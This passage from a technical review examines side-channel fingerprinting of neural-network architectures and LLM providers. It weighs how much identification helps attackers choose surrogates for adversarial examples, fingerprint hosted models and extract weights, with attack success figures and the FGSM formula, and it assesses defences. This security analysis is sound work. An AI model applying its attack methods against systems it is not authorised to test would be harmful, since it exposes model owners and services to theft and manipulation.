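| Sampling temperature | Engine, library or GPU | 46 to 80% | 30 to 49% | Wimbauer and colleagues |
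| Provider | Whether the model is the claimed one | AUROC 0.971 | AUROC 0.880 | Bruckner |

New hardware should affect timing most. When a GPU serves one user at a time, the gap between tokens is roughly the time needed to read all the model's weights from memory. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each has 14 gigabytes of weights, which take 7 milliseconds to read at 2 terabytes per second and 4.7 milliseconds at 3 terabytes per second. On the GPU with faster memory, a model with 10.5 billion parameters would also take 7 milliseconds. A classifier trained on the other GPU could easily mistake the larger model for the smaller one.

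Batching adds variation even when the hardware stays the same. An engine processes several customers' requests together, and larger batches generally take longer per step, so the timing gaps can depend on how busy the service is. In experiments by Wimbauer and colleagues, an unfamiliar batch size also changed the text of the answers. They call the loss of accuracy marginal, but for one Qwen model, GPU identification accuracy fell from 100 to 68 per cent.

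Bruckner's data include 34 pairs of providers that served the same model. The median distance between them was 0.227, compared with 0.140 for two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 for different models. Most pairs were therefore recognisably the same model. Ten were further apart than the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models. A typical pair of different models is further apart than this threshold, so Bruckner overstates the result in writing that these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do. The differences in these ten pairs could be caused by compression, updated weights or a substituted model, among other things.

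A new version of a model can change its fingerprint without changing its architecture, as the two Qwen3-14B models show. Bruckner expects fingerprints to drift as developers update their models and recommends refreshing the reference recordings, but he has measured stability only over a short period. Conversely, a side-channel classifier might miss a change in architecture if the new version's speed and message format were similar to the old one's.

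Attackers can repeat enrolment after each change if the service is public and the provider discloses which model is running. They can buy access, send their own prompts and record labelled traffic from the provider's hardware, without owning a GPU. This doesn't work for a company's private model, because attackers can't collect labelled examples of it through a public service.

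## What identification is worth to an attacker

Identifying a network's family is seldom an attacker's final goal. Patwari et al. and Nazari et al. both treat it as preparation for a second attack, and both test how much it helps with adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a cat with a few pixels changed so that a classifier labels it a dog.

### Why the choice of surrogate matters

To alter an image efficiently, an attacker needs to know how each pixel affects the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest techniques, changes every pixel of an image x by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the error L:

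x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Calculating the gradient ∇ₓL requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can calculate it on a surrogate model and hope that the altered image also fools the victim. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, reports that this often works when the attacker will accept any wrong answer, but rarely when the attacker wants a particular one. Knowing the victim's family should help the attacker choose a better surrogate.

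*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) tests how much the architecture matters. The researchers trained 72 versions of AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and used each one as a surrogate to attack every model trained for the same task. The attacks worked much better when the surrogate and the victim had the same architecture, even if their training images came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, most attacks barely worked, and crude alterations, such as covering part of the image with a black square, sometimes did better.

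"The same architecture" in that study means the same variant, so the results do not show whether another member of the family would be a good surrogate. Results on commercial systems are less clear. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked major cloud services and found that no surrogate architecture was consistently best. They also argue that similarity between models is not well defined.

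Even when a surrogate has the right architecture and training data, an attack's success still depends a lot on chance. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) used 102 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Two of them served as surrogates to estimate how well each adversarial example would work on the other 100. The two surrogates' overall agreement was only about 0.8.

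### The test on DenseNet-121

Patwari and colleagues attacked a DenseNet-121 with eight sets of surrogates. They had retrained all the models on CIFAR-10, so the attacker knew the victim's task and had suitable training data. For each set, they divided 6,000 test images equally among the surrogates and altered the images with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools a model. The victim labelled about 83 per cent of the images correctly before the changes.

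| Surrogates | Accuracy after the attack (%) | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, ResNet-50, EfficientNet | 63.9 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-50, -101, -152 | 61.0 | 23.1 |
| MobileNet, MobileNetV2 | 59.5 | 24.0 |
| MobileNet, VGG-16, EfficientNet | 58.1 | 25.6 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet | 53.6 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-152, MobileNetV2, DenseNet-201 | 52.0 | 31.1 |
| VGG-16, -19 | 51.1 | 31.7 |
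| DenseNet-121, -169, -201 | 28.2 | 54.9 |

Patwari and colleagues conclude that knowing the family doubles the attack's effectiveness. But the DenseNet set includes DenseNet-121 itself, and an attacker who knows only the family might not have the exact variant.

We can use the mixed sets to estimate how much this matters. The first and fifth rows differ only in that DenseNet-121 replaces ResNet-50. Each model supplied a third of the images, so the 10.2-point difference between the rows means that the DenseNet-121 images caused a drop about 31 points larger than the ResNet-50 images did. If the ResNet-50 images caused a drop of 23 points, the average for the ResNet set, the DenseNet-121 images caused a drop of about 54 points. The same reasoning applied to the sixth row gives a drop of about 46 points for DenseNet-201.

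These rough estimates suggest that a close relative of the victim's architecture is nearly as good a surrogate as the exact architecture, and much better than an unrelated network. They also suggest that the DenseNet-121 surrogate was trained separately from the victim, because DeepFool should have fooled the victim almost every time if the two had shared weights.

DeepFool makes the comparison harder to interpret because it looks for the smallest change that fools each surrogate, and that size may differ between surrogates. Part of the difference between sets may therefore come from the size of the changes. Patwari and colleagues do not report these sizes, and they did not test random changes of equal size. A comparison with a fixed limit on the size of the changes would be more informative.

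### The test on ResNet-101

Nazari and colleagues used DeepFool on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-101 as the victim and an accuracy of 81.7 per cent before the attack.

| Surrogates | Drop in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| VGG-19, Inception-v3, MobileNetV2 | 12 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, VGG-13, DenseNet-121 | 17 |
| ResNet-50, VGG-16, ConvNeXt-Small | 23 |
| ResNet-18, -34, -152 | 41 |
| ResNet-101 | 68 |

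The paper presents the first three rows as random mixtures, but the third contains a ResNet, so the range for mixtures without a relative of the victim is 12 to 17 per cent. The same-family set leaves out ResNet-101, which makes it a fairer test of family knowledge than the DenseNet set. By this measure, knowing the family makes the attack two to three times as effective.

The 68 per cent figure is harder to interpret. Nazari and colleagues say that identification turns the attack into a white-box one, in which the attacker can see inside the victim model. But knowing the architecture does not give the attacker the weights. They used public pretrained models and do not say whether the surrogate and the victim had the same weights. If they did, the last row measures the value of having the victim itself. Otherwise, it measures the value of knowing the exact variant, which a family classifier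 does not identify.

An attacker's average result also depends on how often the classifier is right. If it is right with probability p, and the attacker always uses surrogates from the family it names, the expected drop is

p × (drop with the right family) + (1 − p) × (drop with a wrong family).

If p is 0.84, roughly what an ordinary user achieved on new variants, and the drops are 41 and 15 per cent, the expected drop is about 37 per cent. The classifier's errors would therefore make the drop only about four percentage points smaller. Both tests used a single convolutional victim, so the size of the benefit for other networks is uncertain.

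### Tests without a comparison

*Energon* reports an average success rate of over 93 per cent against two of Google's vision transformers. FGSM fooled the smaller one in 83 per cent of cases and the larger one in 99 per cent. PGD, which repeats the FGSM step many times, fooled them in 95 and 99 per cent of cases, respectively.

The study reports no result for a surrogate with the wrong architecture, so we cannot tell how much the side channel contributed. It also does not report the size of the changes, and if they were large, almost any surrogate might have reached 93 per cent. The researchers could settle this by repeating the attack with, for example, one of the two Microsoft Swin transformers already in their collection as the surrogate.

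*Energon* also describes a substitute for a German-to-English translation model, built with the number of layers and attention heads the side channel revealed. The substitute's BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, was between 93.1 and 93.5. The attacker did not know the width of the feed-forward layers, but the score hardly changed across the three widths the researchers tried. They did not test the wrong number of layers or heads, so getting those wrong might have made just as little difference.

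### What a wrong label yields

When crafting adversarial examples, an attacker who trusts a wrong label seems to do about as well as one who never ran the classifier. In the test on DenseNet-121, surrogates from a single wrong family caused drops of 23 to 32 points, about the same as mixtures without a DenseNet.

The nearest family may be no better as a surrogate than any other wrong family. The classifiers of Patwari and colleagues sometimes confused ResNet with DenseNet, which also has shortcut connections. But of the three wrong families, ResNets were the worst surrogates for DenseNet-121, and VGGs, which have no shortcuts, were the best. The similarity between two networks' traces may have little to do with whether the networks make the same mistakes.

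An "unknown" result can also help, since the attacker can then use a varied mixture of surrogates, which has some chance of including a model related to the target. In the DenseNet test, replacing just one of three unrelated surrogates with a DenseNet helped noticeably.

A wrong label does much more harm in some other uses. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, an attack that tries to recover a network's weights from the electromagnetic emissions of a Jetson Nano. It assumes the attacker already knows the architecture, and it required about 15 million traces recorded over ten days. An attacker who started with the wrong architecture could waste all ten days.

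### When most workloads are unfamiliar

An attacker scanning many machines also needs to know how often a positive identification is right. This depends on how many of the machines run a network from a known family. If that share is π, the classifier correctly identifies a share r of those networks, and it wrongly accepts a share f of everything else, the proportion of its identifications that are right is

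πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose an attacker observes 10,000 workloads, of which 500 (5 per cent) belong to known families. At 90 per cent recall, the classifier correctly identifies 450 of those 500. With a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent, it also assigns 950 of the other 9,500 workloads to a known family. Only 450 of its 1,400 identifications, or 32 per cent, are right.

The table varies these invented figures. Recall stays at 90 per cent, and 88.9 per cent is the false acceptance rate in *FLINT*.

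| Workloads from known families (%) | False acceptance rate (%) | Right identifications | Wrong identifications | Share right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 450 | 950 | 32 |
| 5 | 1 | 450 | 95 | 83 |
| 5 | 88.9 | 450 | 8,446 | 5 |
| 80 | 10 | 7,200 | 200 | 97 |
| 80 | 88.9 | 7,200 | 1,778 | 80 |

In the third row, the classifier's answers are no more reliable than what the attacker knew before the measurement, that 5 per cent of workloads come from known families. In the last row, the same poor rejection rate does little harm because most workloads come from known families. The classifier would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.5 per cent for 90 per cent of its answers to be right when only 5 per cent of workloads come from known families.

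An attacker with a single target may know much more at the start than one scanning a cloud provider's machines. If the target's documentation mentions an image classifier on a Jetson board, the chance that the classifier belongs to a popular family could be far above 5 per cent.

### The same argument about websites

Website-fingerprinting researchers have argued for years about how base rates affect an attack's value. Critics of closed-world tests say that recognising one of a hundred pages proves little when a user can visit any page on the web. Even a small false-positive rate then produces more false alarms than correct detections, because people rarely visit the pages the attacker is looking for. Others reply that an attacker can train on many other pages, accept only the most confident matches, and wait for a suspect to visit the same page again.

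Each side is right at different base rates. The best attack in the Tor study discussed earlier detected 90 per cent of visits to monitored pages, with a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent. If 5 per cent of all visits were to monitored pages, about 90 per cent of the attack's alarms would be correct. If 0.1 per cent were, about 15 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

In some ways, neural networks are easier targets than websites. There are far fewer popular architectures than popular pages, and a published architecture does not change daily as a news page does. A larger share of victims may therefore use an architecture that the attacker's classifier was trained on.

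However, training examples from outside the list are harder to collect for neural networks than for web pages. Anyone can load thousands of ordinary web pages as examples of unmonitored traffic. An attacker can run public networks that are not of interest, but cannot run the private designs that the classifier most needs to reject. Repeated observation may not help either, because if a private network resembles a ResNet in one trace, it will probably resemble a ResNet in the next.

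### Public and private designs

A public model family is unfamiliar to a classifier only until an attacker enrols it. Anwar and colleagues found that recording one profile of a new model can take about a minute. The attacker also needs suitable hardware and has to know the model exists, but neither requirement is much of an obstacle for small models that developers publish with their code. For these families, a poor result in a held-out-family test would be a temporary problem for the attacker.

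An attacker who enrols new families every few months will still misidentify some that were released since the last update. Changes in software and hardware can also make old traces less useful, so the attacker has to repeat enrolment for every platform they target.

Many victims probably run public models that a developer has retrained. Patwari and colleagues rely on this assumption but do not count how many products use such models, and that count would determine which row of the base-rate table is realistic.

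An attacker has no copy of a private design to run. If the owner offers it as a public service, however, the attacker can record the service's network traffic and enrol it under the product's name. The classifier could then recognise the service elsewhere, for instance behind a reseller's website. But the name would not reveal the architecture, and the attacker would still have no surrogate. Enrolling a public model, by contrast, provides the full design and usually the weights as well as a label.

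The models that owners most want to protect are the hardest to identify in a way that helps an attacker. For a private model built from familiar layers, reconstructing the architecture layer by layer would be more useful than a family label, but reconstruction requires much better measurements.

### From the architecture to the weights

Identifying an architecture does not reveal the weights, which the developer paid to train. Recovering them from a side channel is a separate and much harder problem. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) tested how well correlation power analysis, a technique from attacks on encryption, can recover weights. The attacker makes several guesses at a weight, predicts for each how the chip's power draw would vary over many known inputs, and keeps the guess whose predictions best match the measurements.

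The attack follows the running total that a chip keeps as it computes a layer. After the chip multiplies input xᵢ by weight wᵢ, the total is

zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢxᵢ + zᵢ.

Rounding makes many guesses at a weight indistinguishable. In the 16-bit format that Qaiss and colleagues studied, numbers just above 8 are about 0.0078 apart. If the total is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the chip rounds the result back to 8. Every weight that gives a product this small leaves the same total, so the attacker cannot use that step to distinguish them.

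Depth also makes the weights harder to recover, because the data in later layers vary less from one input to the next and so provide less evidence about them. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements, who needed fewer than ten traces to recover an AES encryption key. Copying a small eight-layer network closely enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 traces, and copying VGG-11 took 20,000. For ResNet-18, even 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computation alone would have cost more than $5,000.

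With realistic noise, the attack failed within the first two layers. The researchers estimated the noise level from BarraCUDA, which three of them had helped to develop, and simulated 12.24 million traces of a trained EfficientNet. They recovered 33.9 per cent of the weights in the first layer exactly and 1.7 per cent in the second.

This is strong evidence against the idea that an attacker who knows the architecture can simply go on to extract the weights. But it applies to only one technique, and the researchers leave open whether networks that use integer arithmetic would be easier targets.

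An attacker may not need exact weights. In the noise-free simulation, approximate copies of the eight-layer network produced adversarial examples that worked about as well as those made on the victim, and better than those from an ordinary surrogate. Qaiss and colleagues made partial copies by keeping the early layers they had recovered and retraining the rest. The more layers they recovered, the less training data they needed and the better the adversarial examples worked.

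Identification could provide a similar advantage without weight extraction. According to Patwari and colleagues, developers who adapt a public network generally retrain only the last few layers and keep the original weights in the rest. An attacker who identifies the exact public model could then download most of the victim's weights. None of the fingerprinting studies tests this attack, and it would not work if the developer had retrained every layer. Knowing only the family would not be enough, because the attacker would need the right variant and set of published weights.

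### Defences against an attacker who adapts

A defence that works only against an existing classifier may fail once the attacker retrains it on traces recorded with the defence switched on. There is little published evidence on this. The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues lists drawbacks of defences, such as higher latency or a larger chip, but doesn't quantify them, and most of the fingerprinting studies propose defences without testing them.

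| Defence | Measured effect on identification | Main cost | Against an attacker who retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to sensors and counters | None reported | Users lose monitoring tools | Should hold for that channel |
| Running the victim on separate hardware | None reported | Less sharing of hardware | Should hold against programs on other machines |
| Background load as noise | Accuracy fell from 99 to 17 per cent at the heaviest load | Slower application; not measured | Probably weak at moderate loads |
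| Padding model updates to 5 megabytes | Classifier identified no padded windows correctly | Extra traffic; not measured | Weak if families differ in timing or padding |

Patwari and colleagues suggest limiting the Jetson's monitoring tool to administrators, and *Energon* suggests the same for GPU power and temperature readings. Even a retrained classifier cannot use readings that the attacker can no longer get. *Energon* notes that Nvidia's restrictions on its profiling counters have made older GPU attacks less practical, which is some evidence that limiting access works, but the study's own attack used power and temperature instead.

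Attackers can also move to channels that are harder to close. Nazari and colleagues time their own code, which any program can do. They say a clock accurate to about 100 microseconds is enough, so a defender would have to make the clock much coarser for every program. Keeping the processor below its power limit might be more promising, because the slowdown would then never occur. This would reduce peak speed somewhat, and Nazari and colleagues did not test it. An operator might also notice the attack, because an ordinary user has to load at least two-thirds of the idle processor cores to trigger the slowdown.

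How well isolation protects the victim depends on what it still shares with the attacker. Dividing the cache between programs can stop attacks that rely on the cache, but it slows shared systems. Dividing a GPU between customers did not stop the attack in *Energon*, because the sensors cover the whole card. Running the victim on its own processor would stop the clock-slowdown attack, and running it on a separate GPU would stop the attack in *Energon*. Neither would stop an attacker who has a probe or can see the network traffic.

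Noise from background encryption defeated Patwari and colleagues' classifier only at an unrealistically heavy load, and an attacker could also train on noisy traces. If the noise is random and independent of the network, averaging n traces reduces it by a factor of √n. An attacker facing ten times as much noise would then need about a hundred times as many traces, which is a serious obstacle if each trace takes minutes to record but not if it takes milliseconds.

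Noise may protect weights better than it protects architectures. When Qaiss and colleagues added mild noise to their simulation, the attack on the eight-layer network required about 200,000 traces instead of thousands. At four times that noise level, 800,000 traces were not enough. A family classifier needs only the rough shape of a trace, so it can tolerate much more noise.

Some defences protect only the weights. Masking, for example, combines sensitive values with random numbers during the computation and removes the random numbers afterwards. This hides the values but leaves the order and size of the layers largely unchanged, so a classifier trained on masked networks could probably still recognise the family.

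*FLINT* tested padding against a classifier that had not seen padded traffic. An attacker could record traffic from padded convolutional networks and train the classifier on it. If no other family used updates of exactly 5 megabytes, the padding would even make convolutional networks easier to recognise.

Padding every family's updates to the same size would remove that clue, but matching ResNet-50's 102 megabytes would more than double the upload traffic of ResNet-18 and increase that of ResNet-34 by about 17 per cent. The pause for local training would still reveal something about the computation, so the defender would also have to delay the faster models. In the study by Pouryousef and colleagues, changing the wording around a prompt reduced classification accuracy on language-model traffic, but an attacker could presumably train on varied wording too.

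**Switching between models.** *Energon* also proposes that a service choose at random, for each input, among several compressed variants of its model. An attacker cannot enrol private variants directly, but if they all belong to one family, the experiments on new variants suggest that a classifier might still recognise that family. Using several families would be safer, though the owner would have to train and maintain all of them.

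A defender can also assume that the attacker will learn the family, and can try to make this knowledge less useful. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary inputs, aims to do this. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) describes how to test it separately against attackers who share the victim's architecture, its training data, both or neither. This defence does not rely on keeping the architecture secret, so retraining the side-channel classifier would not defeat it. But it would not help a developer who mainly worries that a competitor might copy the design.
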